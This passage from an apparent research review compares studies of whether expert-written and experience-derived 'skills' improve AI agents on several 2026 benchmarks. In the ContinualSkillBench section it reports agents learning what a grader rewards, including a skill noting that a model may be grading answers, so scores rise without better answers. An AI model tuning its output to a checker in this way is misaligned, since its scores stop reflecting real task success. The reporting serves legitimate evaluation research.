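If a skill supplies a procedure that the model lacks, a model that knows more should gain less from it. The 18 pairs in version 1.1 give only weak support for this. The six pairs that did best without skills gained 13.4 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the weakest six 17.2. Across all 18, success without skills is practically uncorrelated with the gain from adding them. The weakest agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, perhaps because it opened the skills in fewer than half of its runs and often failed even when it did.

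The smaller gain among the strongest six is partly a statistical artefact. Lucky runs without skills raise an agent's baseline and lower its measured gain by the same amount. GPT-5.5 had the two highest baselines, in OpenHands and Codex, and still gained 15.8 and 19.7 points.

Vals AI (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reran SkillsBench on some of the models from the June version and many newer ones, with three runs per task in each condition. Its page of 19 November ranks 36 entries by their success with skills and gives lifts for ten of them, from +17.6 points for Grok 4.6 to +25.4 for MiniMax-M3. These ten lifts average 21.0 points, but the ten entries are not a random sample, so the average isn't an estimate for all 36. If these are the ten largest lifts, every other entry gained no more than 17.6 points.

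The ten scores without skills, calculated by subtracting each lift from the score with skills, ranged from about 19% for Qwen 3.8 27B to about 45% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Skills raised these two scores by similar amounts, 19.0 and 21.0 points respectively. Among these ten, as among the earlier 18, the score without skills does little to predict the size of the lift. Even the best entry with skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved only 69.8% of the tasks, so there is still plenty of room for skills to help. It cost nine cents per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 61.6% at $4.52 per task.

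Three models have reported gains from skills in both June and the rerun, all in OpenHands. MiniMax M3 gained 23.3 points in June and 25.4 in the rerun, Grok 4.3 gained 18.8 and 21.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 and 21.2. Most of Sonnet's change comes from its score without skills, which fell from 33.5% in June to about 28% in the rerun. Because results shifted this much between two runs of the same benchmark, a difference of a few points between models means little.

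Skills still help strong models overall on SkillsBench, but the benchmark leaves out tasks on which skills made no difference. A stronger model may need skills on fewer of the tasks that people bring to it, and a fixed set of difficult tasks can't show that.

### Skills written before the first attempt

In February, cold-start skills lowered the average success rate of the five pairs that tried them by 1.3 points, from 22.3% without skills. Only Opus 4.6 did better with its own skills, by 1.4 points, and GPT-5.2 did 5.6 points worse. Li and colleagues concluded in the abstract that models "cannot reliably author the procedural knowledge they benefit from consuming". Others often cite the result as evidence that agents can't learn useful skills by themselves.

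In this experiment, the researchers added a note to the task telling the model to work out what knowledge it needed, write one to five skill documents and then use them to solve the task. The model wrote the documents before attempting the task or getting any feedback, so they could contain only what it already knew. Many were vague, for example advising the use of a particular data library without explaining how. On manufacturing and finance tasks, the models often didn't realise that they needed special knowledge. The result shows that writing down existing knowledge first adds nothing on average. The experiment didn't test skills learned from experience, which a model writes after it has attempted tasks and seen what failed.

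The June version used separate sessions to write the skills and solve the task. The first session received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with an instruction not to solve the task. The second, with no memory of the first, attempted the task using the skills the first had written. The results were worse than in February.

| Harness and model | No skills | Cold-start skills | Expert-written skills |
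|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs from tasks with extreme gaps between conditions. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. This would explain why the skills didn't help, but not why success fell by 11 points, since an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none. Missing runs may explain up to three points of Gemini's loss if the researchers counted them as failures, but much of the rest remains unexplained.

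In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes interfered with the task. The two sessions shared a workspace, and on one task the first session used up the run before it finished writing the skill. On another, the agent wrote a skill stating that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the second session followed it and calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed that task's verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well, so some of the failures came from the test. The clearest success came from a skill that contained the answer to its one task, because the first session had inspected the program it was meant to write about and listed the exact parts that needed fixing.

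### Public skills in software projects

SkillsBench uses unusually good skills. Li and colleagues scored skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Published skills averaged 6.2 out of 12, while those in the benchmark averaged 10.1. *SkillsBench Review* praises the benchmark for testing each task with and without skills, but questions whether it reflects how people develop and use skills in practice.

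*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 98 popular public skills for software work and paired each with a real software project. A model read each skill and wrote ten requirements that should call for it, and a model given another prompt turned the requirements into tests. The harness loaded the whole skill at the start, so the agent didn't have to find it. Four pairs of harness and model attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 comparisons.

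The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69% of the comparisons, the agent got the same result with and without the skill, and in about half of those it passed every test both times. Of the 98 skills, four helped and two did harm to a statistically significant degree, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. At a 5% threshold, up to five of 98 useless skills would be expected to look significant by chance, so finding six is weak evidence that any of them matter. The two largest effects look real, though, because they appeared with all four harness-model pairs.

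The most helpful skill covers Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. With the skill, all 40 runs used the library and success rose by 17.7 points. Without it, half the runs wrote their own code to read settings, which often failed in cases such as one setting overriding another. The most harmful skill, a guide to concurrent programming in Python, lowered the score by 17.0 points.

Han and colleagues traced another loss to a file location in the skill's template. The task asked for automation files in a folder called ci. The skill contained a template for almost exactly such a file, but its first line placed the file in the folder where GitHub normally looks for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied that location along with the rest of the template, so the files were missing from ci when the tests ran. The agent passed all 16 tests without the skill and two with it.

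A skill can also be useful to one agent and redundant for another. Without a skill for the testing tool Vitest, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the tools it needed to run its tests on four of ten requirements. With the skill it did so on all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three pairs of model and harness installed them almost every time anyway and showed no consistent gain. Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when Kimi K2.6 ran in a different harness. But most of the effects were close to zero and each agent tried each requirement only once per condition, so chance would produce many such reversals.

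Differences between the models probably don't explain why SkillsBench found larger gains. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, but on SWE-Skills-Bench it gained 0.6 in Claude Code and lost 0.3 in Codex. The differences in skills and tasks matter more. Software was already one of the fields with the smallest gains on SkillsBench, and the SWE-Skills-Bench requirements spell out what the result should do, so a capable agent has less to learn from a skill. The scoring also differs, since SkillsBench gives credit only when a task passes every check. A model wrote the SWE-Skills-Bench requirements from the skills, which should favour the skills if anything, so the small gain is stronger evidence that these skills help little. A company's own skills might still help more, because they describe things no model could have learned in training.

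Neither benchmark reproduces how people normally use skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from agents that receive the right skill for the task and have no memory of earlier work. In practice, an agent picks from whatever its user has installed. The benchmark will compare agents given no skill, a skill chosen for them, or their own choice from a library, each with and without memory. The paper describes the design, with tasks in materials science and biology, but does not yet report results.

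### The missing length-matched control

Neither version of SkillsBench gives the agent without skills other text of the same length as the skills. Two controls could fill this gap, and they would test different things.

The first would add irrelevant text of the same length. There is little reason to think this would help, since SWE-Skills-Bench loaded an entire skill into every run with skills and the average score barely moved. Irrelevant text is more likely to distract the agent, in which case the measured lift is slightly lower than the value of the skills' content.

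The second control would give the agent the same facts without the step-by-step instructions, for instance in a page from a statistics manual. It matters more than the first because it would show whether agents benefit from the instructions or just from information they lacked. In the flooding task, the decisive information may have been just the name of one distribution. If plain reference material did as well as the skills, SkillsBench would mostly be measuring gaps in the models' knowledge.

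In February, Li and colleagues argued that the failure of cold-start skills suggests that a skill's structure matters, since the model had the same context budget in that condition. The failure fits at least as well with the view that a skill's information matters instead, because cold-start skills have the structure of a skill but contain nothing the model didn't already know. The June version is more cautious and notes that the result also reflects agents not finding the skills and interference between writing the skills and solving the task. The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether to install a skill, but it determines whether people writing skills should put their effort into procedures or good documentation.

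## Turning an agent's own experience into skills, 2026

The cold-start skills on SkillsBench added nothing on average, but an agent that has attempted a hundred similar tasks can record new information, such as which steps failed and which answers the verifier accepted. In the broadest study of skills written from such experience, they helped in three out of four combinations but raised success by only about two points on average. Most of the larger gains come from experiments that also gave the model information it couldn't get by rereading its own work.

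### From many attempts to one skill

Huang and colleagues deliberately used a simple extraction pipeline in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, so that the results would depend on the models and not on the engineering. The target model attempts the tasks and later uses the skill. The extractor model reads the target's trajectories and writes the skill. The same model can fill both roles.

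1. The target attempts half of the tasks in a domain, and the harness keeps every trajectory with its outcome.
2. The extractor reads one trajectory at a time and notes up to three patterns. From a success it takes strategies worth repeating, and from a failure it takes mistakes to avoid. Each pattern has a name and a description of two to four sentences, without file names, error messages or other details of the particular task.
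3. The extractor merges these lists ten at a time. It removes duplicates, makes narrow patterns more general and drops vague ones, then merges the results again until one list remains. With 200 trajectories, that takes 20 merges, then two, then one.
4. The extractor turns the final list into one written skill of at most 3,000 characters, covering what to do, what to avoid and how to check the result.
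5. The harness puts the skill in the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every task. The target then attempts the other half of the tasks three times, with and without the skill.

The skill is always in the prompt, so the target never has to find it or decide to open it. The experiment therefore tests only the skill's content.

Huang and colleagues ran the pipeline in five domains: household chores (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), questions that need web search (SEAL-0) and tool calls over several turns (BFCL-v4). Six models served as targets and five as extractors, which makes 150 combinations. The sixth model, Qwen3.5 9B, couldn't reliably follow the extraction steps. For an extractor E, a target M and a domain D, the study averages the skill lift in two ways:

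```
extraction efficacy(E, D)  = average lift over the six targets M
target evolvability(M, D)  = average lift over the five extractors E
```

Extraction efficacy measures how well a model writes skills for others, and target evolvability measures how much a model gains from skills based on its own attempts. The table shows SpreadsheetBench results for two of the six targets, and the last row gives each extractor's efficacy over all six.

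| Target | No skill | Skill by GPT-5.4 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3.1 Pro | By Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | By Qwen3.5 35B | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | +4.3 | +9.0 | +14.0 | +14.7 | +6.3 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.7% | +1.2 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Efficacy, all six targets | | +1.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +5.9 | +3.3 | |

GPT-5.4 solved 37.2% of the spreadsheet tasks without a skill. The five skills raised that by an average of 9.7 points, which is the model's evolvability. All five skills came from the same attempts, so apart from chance, the difference between lifts of 4.3 and 14.7 points is due to the extractor.

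### Frequent gains, small on average

The quarter of combinations in which skills did harm was spread unevenly across the domains. The average lift over all 150 is 2.3 points.

| Domain | Average lift | Combinations with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | +3.6 | 13% |
| BFCL-v4 | +2.9 | 17% |
| SEAL-0 | +2.3 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | +2.1 | 13% |
| ALFWorld | +0.5 | 47% |

The loss rate for ALFWorld is especially uncertain. Its scores move in steps of a quarter of a point, which implies about 400 attempts per score, so chance can easily shift a difference by two or three points. The largest loss there is 3.5 points. The five lifts for each target also share one baseline, so a lucky run without skills can turn several small gains into losses at once. Three of the six targets account for 12 of the 14 losses on ALFWorld. A few lucky baselines would produce this pattern, but so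 would those three models following the skills badly, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

The gains look more fragile in a second test, in which Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet experiment in Claude Code and Codex, where the agent works with tools interactively. The average gain over 12 combinations was 0.4 points, compared with 3.6 in the original set-up. GPT-5.4 solved 53.5% of the tasks in Codex without any skill, so changing the harness helped it more than the best skill had. A gain of 0.4 points is practically zero, and these harnesses are closer to what people use, though the researchers see the same overall pattern in both tests, a modest gain with wide variation.

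### Why the best solver isn't the best skill writer

On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 was the best at solving tasks but the worst at writing skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the best skills, though it solved only 25.0% of the tasks. The next table averages the results over the five domains, which gives a rough summary because the domains differ in difficulty and scoring.

| Model | Success without skills | Average lift as target | Average lift from the skills it wrote |
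|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | +4.8 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 46.4% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.7% | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.7% | +0.9 | – |

The two small commercial models wrote the best skills, about a point better than those from the larger models in the same families. The gap is small enough that some of it could be chance. The table is good evidence that being better at solving tasks doesn't make a model better at writing skills, but weaker evidence that it makes a model worse.

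Two skills for GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench suggest a reason. The one Flash-Lite wrote, which added 14.7 points, contains a warning about formulas that Python programs write into cells. Nothing computes such a formula until a spreadsheet program opens the file, so the test reads no value from the cell. The skill instructs the agent to calculate the result in Python and write the number instead. GPT-5.4's own skill, written from the same attempts, added 4.3 points. It contains advice such as "Resolve the contract before coding", which is sensible but prevents no particular mistake.

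The pipeline's instructions may have contributed. They ask for general patterns without task details, and each merge makes the patterns more abstract. A model that follows these instructions closely would end up with general advice, although the researchers didn't test this. The formula warning also partly reflects how the benchmark reads files, since someone who opened the same workbook in Excel would usually see the right number.

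Other studies have found different relations between how strong a model is and how well it writes skills. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) reports that stronger models wrote better skills for web browsing and that these skills also helped weaker agents. The attempts a skill is based on may also matter. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote one skill from GPT-5.4's spreadsheet attempts and another from Qwen3.5 9B's, the first helped all six target models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the second lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points. This comparison of only two skills is suggestive at best, but a team could reasonably have a strong agent gather the experience and try several models as writers.

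### What the useful skills contained

A skill's format made no measurable difference in one test. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite a spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist and plain prose, and none of the six targets did reliably better with any of these versions.

A skill's apparent quality is a poor guide to how well it works. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same target and domain and asked which would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is about chance. When the two skills differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. That figure may rest on as few as 19 pairs, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 tends to choose polished general advice over awkward but useful specifics.

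To find what did matter, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare good and bad skills, with their results shown, and propose seven criteria. They kept the three that agreed best with actual performance: whether the skill explains why agents fail, whether it gives concrete steps that name the objects and tools involved, and whether it forbids specific harmful actions. Using these three, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill in 73.8% of the 151 pairs. The criteria came from pairs in the same experiment, so they would probably work less well on skills from elsewhere.

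The researchers then added the three criteria to the extractor's instructions and compared the new skills with the original ones for three targets in three domains. The new skills did better in all nine combinations, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, with an average of 1.55. If the criteria had no effect, nine improvements out of nine would happen about once in 500 tries. As a control, the researchers tried seven generic criteria, such as clarity, completeness and formatting, that GPT-5.4 had proposed without seeing any results. These lowered success by 0.59 points on average.

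The improved instructions made bad skills less harmful but not always useful. Qwen3.5 35B solved 57.2% of ALFWorld tasks with no skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the improved one. Gemini also remained slightly below its no-skill score on SpreadsheetBench with the improved skill.

### Successes and failures as raw material

Extractors need at least some successful attempts. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts in the pool from 0% to 100%, skills extracted from failures alone were consistently the worst. A pool of mostly successful attempts worked best for software repairs, while a pool with many failures worked best on ALFWorld, perhaps because failed attempts show which commands the simulation rejects.

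In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same floor by writing each skill from five attempts and varying how many had succeeded. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, success was 50.0% without a skill, 79.2% with skills from five successes and 47.7% with skills from five failures. One success among the five was enough for about two thirds of the gain. In all six pairings of model and benchmark, skills from failures alone did worse than no skill. These gains are far larger than Huang and colleagues', apparently because the agent was tested on the same tasks the attempts came from.

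The extractor also needs labels showing which attempts succeeded. When Jiang and colleagues removed the labels from a pool of three successes and two failures, Gemini's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 74.6% to 40.0%, ten points below its result without any skill. A skill drawn from experience therefore depends on the verifier that judged the attempts, and an agent whose results nobody checks may write its own mistakes into its skills.

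### Tasks chosen because agents fail them

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *SkillLearnBench* to give skills the greatest chance to help. The benchmark has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with two to six versions of each. For a task to qualify, an agent without skills had to pass at most five of ten runs on every version, and an agent with expert-written skills had to pass every version at least once. The researchers excluded a task about finding fake references in a bibliography, for example, because agents could do it with an ordinary web search.

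For each task, a model sees one version and writes skills, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on every version. Six models wrote skills using four methods. In the first, cold start, the model writes them in a single pass. With self-feedback, it attempts the task with its skills, reviews the trajectory and revises them. With teacher feedback, it can question an expert who has the expert-written skills and gives hints without revealing them. The fourth is Skill Creator, Anthropic's multi-step procedure for writing skills. The averages cover all six writers.

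| Skills | Success | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 0% |
| Skill Creator | 27.3% | 27% |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5% | 27% |
| Cold-start | 30.4% | 32% |
| Self-feedback | 31.1% | 33% |
| Best single combination | 38.8% | 45% |
| Expert-written | 74.5% | 100% |

The best of the 24 combinations closed only 45% of the 64.3-point gap between no skills and expert-written ones, and luck probably helped, since it was the best of so many. It used a cold-start skill, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote without attempting the task. On average, letting the model attempt the task and review its own work added 0.7 points to what it could write straight away, so the models in this test learned almost nothing from experience without outside information.

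Skills written by stronger models helped more, but only up to a point. Averaged over the four methods, skills by the smallest Claude and Gemini models led to 26.9% and 22.0% success, while those by the middle and largest models of each family all led to 31% to 32%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the largest models put too many details from one version of a task into a skill. On a task about earthquakes near the Pacific plate, Claude Opus 4.6 hard-coded the plate name and map projection in its skill, which then failed on versions with a different plate. Sonnet's skill instead gave steps for finding the right column and choosing a projection.

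Specific content can be useful, and the best skills in Huang and colleagues' study were the specific ones. In a task about counting objects in a video, skills written with teacher feedback contained the exact settings for the matching program and led to 53.3% success, compared with 40.0% for expert-written skills and 20.0% for the other three methods. Unlike the name of a plate, those settings worked for every version of the task. A skill writer has to tell these two kinds of detail apart, which is hard after seeing only one version.

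Generated skills sometimes lacked code that the agent needed. In a task about calibrating a lake simulation, they described the procedure correctly and the agent followed them, but it had to improvise the search for good settings and succeeded at most 16.7% of the time on average. With the expert-written skills, which included code for the search, it succeeded 80.0% of the time. About a third of the expert-written skills in the benchmark contain scripts, compared with almost none of the generated ones.

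As on SkillsBench, leaving out tasks on which skills make no difference inflates the possible gain. Zhong and colleagues left out tasks that agents could already do and tasks they failed even with expert-written skills. They also rewrote expert-written skills that missed the hard part of a task, and improved their descriptions so that agents would open them. Together, these choices produce a lift of 64 points, four times the average on SkillsBench. If one office task in four were like these and skills did nothing for the rest, the overall lift would be 16 points.

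A baseline near 10% also makes harm hard to see, because the success rate has little room to fall. That may be why cold-start skills look so much better here than on SkillsBench. On the two tasks about sorting files and simulating the lake, where agents without skills succeeded 16.7% of the time, all four methods made them worse on average. The share of the gap closed has the opposite bias. It compares the generated skills with expert-written ones that the researchers had tuned to these tasks, so the generated skills look weaker than they would beside ordinary public ones.

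### Revision with and without outside information

To see whether more rounds of revision help, Zhong and colleagues tested self-feedback and teacher feedback over four rounds on three tasks: planning schedules, writing offer letters and filling in court forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the skills. With self-feedback, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, and the agent's steps drifted away from those of a correct solution. With teacher feedback, success rose steadily through the fourth round. They conclude that a model needs new information from outside to keep improving a skill.

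This experiment alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers one writer and 17 task versions, and the main results for the same three tasks go in the opposite direction. Averaged over all six writers, with fewer rounds, success was 53.5% with self-feedback and 30.9% with teacher feedback. The teacher also had access to the expert-written skills, which few users could provide.

A larger comparison, *VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), supports the conclusion more firmly. GPT-5.5 revised skills for tasks from SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench using four revision methods. It always saw the task, the skill, the skill's scripts and a past trajectory, and the researchers varied what else it saw. The table averages the results across the four methods.

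| Additional information for the revision | Success |
|---|---|
| No revision | 39.5% |
| Nothing more | 39.8% |
| Whether the attempt passed or failed | 40.3% |
| Reports of the tests that failed | 44.7% |
| Full diagnostic output from the verifier | 44.8% |
| Notes comparing the skill with the scripts' source code | 51.2% |

The model gained nothing from reviewing its own work and almost nothing from being given only a verdict. Reports of failed tests added about five points, but they could include the expected values, and the agent then retried the same task. Some of that gain may come from the skill containing the answer.

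The last row shows VISE, the researchers' own system, which doesn't use the verifier. A model reads the scripts in the skill, lists each one's inputs and outputs, and looks for steps the instructions leave out. For the video task, the original instructions only told the agent to inspect the scripts. The revised ones explained how to run the counting program on each frame and use the number it printed. So information the model had overlooked can be useful even if it isn't a verdict.

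Skills revised on one task can still fail when the task changes. Liu and colleagues made 233 variants of SkillsBench tasks with different file formats, data or requirements, and tested skills from eight methods on them without further revision. An agent without skills scored 41 out of 100 on the variants. Skills from five methods raised the score by about 13 to 18 points, and skills from two others raised it by about one point. Skills from the eighth, CoEvoSkills, had raised scores by about 10 points on the original tasks but lowered them by about 5 on the variants.

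A model given detailed feedback can write better skills than people do. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model that checks other agents' work wrote its own library of checking skills after reading failed development tasks and the grader's comments on each item. On held-out tasks, the library raised scores by 11.0 points on the APEX-Agents benchmark and 5.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2, and did better than a library written by people.

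Even with a reliable test, most revisions don't improve a skill. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) let three models revise skills for up to ten rounds on five benchmarks, and dropped any revision that lowered the score on separate validation tasks. Of 388 revisions, 55 set a new best score. In 11 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, the final skill beat the starting one on the validation tasks, and in nine of those it also did better on the test tasks. The gains were 29 to 38 points on SpreadsheetBench and at most 2.3 on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions. On LiveMath, GPT-5.5 did 6.6 points worse on the test tasks with the revised skill.

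In the same experiment, the model saw only successful attempts, only failed ones, or both. Seeing both produced the best skill in nine pairings, failures alone in two, and successes alone in none. This fits with the finding that skills written from failures alone are the worst, because a model needs an example of what works to write its first skill, but needs to see where a skill fails to revise it.

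Liu and colleagues also checked whether extra attempts could replace the revised skill, as they had largely replaced TroVE's function library. They gave GPT-5.5 several attempts at each task with the starting skill and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SearchQA, the score was 77.5%, almost the same as one attempt with the revised skill (77.9%). On SpreadsheetBench, it was 54.8%, against 85.8% with the revised skill. The SearchQA skill was mostly advice on how to phrase answers, and the model could find the right phrasing by chance in a few more attempts. The SpreadsheetBench skill told the model to calculate values, save the file, reopen it and check the cells, and repeated attempts without the skill rarely included all of those steps.

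## Skill libraries compared with keeping the raw experience, 2026

Most experiments on experience-derived skills compare an agent that has skills with one that remembers nothing. A more demanding test is to compare it with an agent that rereads its old attempts and the feedback on them, which might do as well without skills. In earlier tests of this kind, distilling the experience gave a small gain in Tziafas and Kasaei's robot experiments but did not raise AWM's success rate on WebArena. Two benchmarks from 2026 make the comparison more directly, and skills had no overall advantage in either.

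### A hundred tasks in a row

Guan and colleagues built ContinualSkillBench from five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. A language model judged which tasks would teach an agent something useful for which others, and the researchers used these judgements to order each stream from easy to hard. The finance stream begins with finding a company's cash balance in a table. Later tasks require a growth rate and a liquidity ratio, and one near the end requires a program that calculates a company's cost of capital.

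For each task, the agent reads the instructions and a list of its skills, attempts the task, and then gets a score with feedback. It may write a new skill or revise an old one before the next task. The baseline agent starts every task with no memory and no skill library.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, and scored every answer on a normalized scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where both agents gave a valid answer, the agent that worked through the stream in order beat the one that started from scratch in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and domain, by 0.078 on average. With every task counted, it won 13 of the 15, by 0.071 on average.

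That agent has a memory of earlier tasks, feedback on them and a skill library, so the comparison can't show which of these helps. Guan and colleagues therefore tested a version that keeps the memory and feedback but can't write skills, using the two stronger models in three domains. The table shows normalized scores.

| Model and domain | Each task from scratch | Context and feedback | Context, feedback and skills |
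|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

Nearly all of the gain came from context and feedback. The library's contribution ranged from −0.038 to +0.057 and averaged about zero. With every task counted, the averages were 0.569 without skills and 0.568 with them.

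The tie combines different results on two kinds of task. On questions with one exact answer, the agent with skills did better in five of the six pairings and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, which a language model scored against a list of criteria, the agent without skills did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow fixed procedures and output formats but keep it too close to earlier solutions on open-ended questions.

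The evidence for the first half of that explanation is weak. The scores on exact answers correspond to 136 of 158 questions correct with skills and 129 without, a difference of seven. The researchers themselves raise another possible explanation for the second half. An agent that rereads its feedback can learn what the judge rewards, and its answers may then score higher without being much better.

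Agents also learned about the test in other ways. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex got 9 of 28 answers exactly right when it started from scratch and 24 when it worked through the questions in order, with or without a library. A jump that large probably comes from learning the answer format the checker accepts, not from learning medicine. One of Opus 4.7's healthcare skills includes a note that a model may be grading the answer against a list of criteria, and advice to cover several aspects of the question.

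GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote the most skills and called them least often in later tasks. It wrote 384 over the five streams, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. In mathematics, GPT-4o wrote 97 skills from 100 tasks. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model saves fragments instead of merging related experience into one procedure. GPT-4o still gained 0.077 from working through the tasks in order, about the average for the three models, but the researchers didn't run it without skills, so its library may have contributed nothing to that gain.

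### Harder tasks with a frozen library

ContinualSkillBench tests what skills add to experience, while *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills can replace it. SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks in six kinds of work, from debugging code to scheduling meetings. Each kind has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share a procedure, such as collecting every page of results from an online service instead of stopping at the first.

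The agent learns from the first three tasks: a basic case, one that needs an extra step, and a variation. After an attempt, a model, called separately, reads a shortened record of it with the verifier's feedback, then writes a skill, revises one, or leaves the library unchanged. The harness then freezes the library, and the agent faces three harder tasks. The first hides the need for the procedure in a broader request, the second offers a shortcut that passes a shallow check, and the third requires several skills at once.

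Some agents started with an expert-written skill that deliberately covered only the basic case, so that experience could fill the gaps. Agents in the raw-experience control had no skills and instead retrieved the shortened records of the family's learning tasks. The experiment ran ten models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The table shows their success on the harder tasks in four of the conditions.

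| Model | No skills | Expert-started, never revised | Experience-derived, revised after failures | Experience-derived, revised after every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.8% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.2% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.6% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 32.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
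| GPT-5.3-Codex | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 36.7% | 30.0% | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 35.6% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6% | 32.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Average | 34.7% | 32.2% | 32.1% | 35.1% |

Agents that started with an expert-written skill and revised it after every attempt averaged about 35.5%, the best result for any kind of skill. Agents with the raw records averaged 37.6%. Most single-model comparisons also favoured the records. GPT-5.4 did better with skills than with records while it was still learning, but substantially worse on the harder tasks.

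Each cell in the table covers 90 attempts, so a gap of five points is four or five tasks and could easily be chance. The averages cover 900 attempts, but the records' lead of two to three points is still only about one standard error. The experiment is good evidence that these skills were no better than the records they came from, but weak evidence that they were worse. It doesn't contradict the 16-point gain from expert-written skills on SkillsBench, because those skills were meant to be complete.

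The setup also favours the control agent, because the harness retrieved records from the right family and gave it at most three relevant attempts to read. The agent with skills had to choose from a library covering all five families. With hundreds of unsorted attempts, the control agent would need to search them too.

Lei and colleagues also had the agents repeat the three learning tasks with the finished library. Agents using skills derived from experience and revised after failures averaged 44.1% success on the repeated tasks, four points above agents without skills. On the harder tasks, the same libraries lowered success by 2.6 points. The contrast was sharpest for two of the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.3 points on the repeated tasks and lost 3.4 on the harder ones, while Opus 4.6 gained 10.0 and lost 5.6.

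### Bigger libraries and their cost

Lei and colleagues tested whether skills do worse than raw records simply because they are short. They required every revision to add or update at least one script, reference document or template alongside the written instructions. The libraries grew, but average success on the harder tasks didn't rise. Agents using experience-derived skills revised after every attempt went from 0.4 points ahead of the no-skill agents to 1.1 points behind, and those using expert-started skills went from 0.8 points ahead to level.

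Opus 4.6 was an exception, rising from 37.8% to 40.0% with the extra files. Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries and fell from 35.6% without skills to 27.8% with them. The researchers suspect the added files preserved details of the original tasks, such as an overly specific validation script, and later distracted the agent.

Skills also cost money even when they didn't help. Expert-started skills that the agent never revised added about 8 cents per attempted task and lowered success by 2.4 points. With revision and compulsory files, skills added about 12 cents per attempted task, for no gain.

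Average success on the harder tasks differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest kinds of work, but by only about five points between the memory conditions. The raw records were especially competitive in document conversion and research, where Lei and colleagues think summaries lose concrete details.

### Studies in which skills did better

Other comparisons from 2026 come out in favour of skills, or at least level.

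- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, gave agents families of eight or nine related office tasks in order of difficulty. The agents built a library as they went. In a control with Opus 4.6, the harness placed the full history of earlier tasks in front of each new one.
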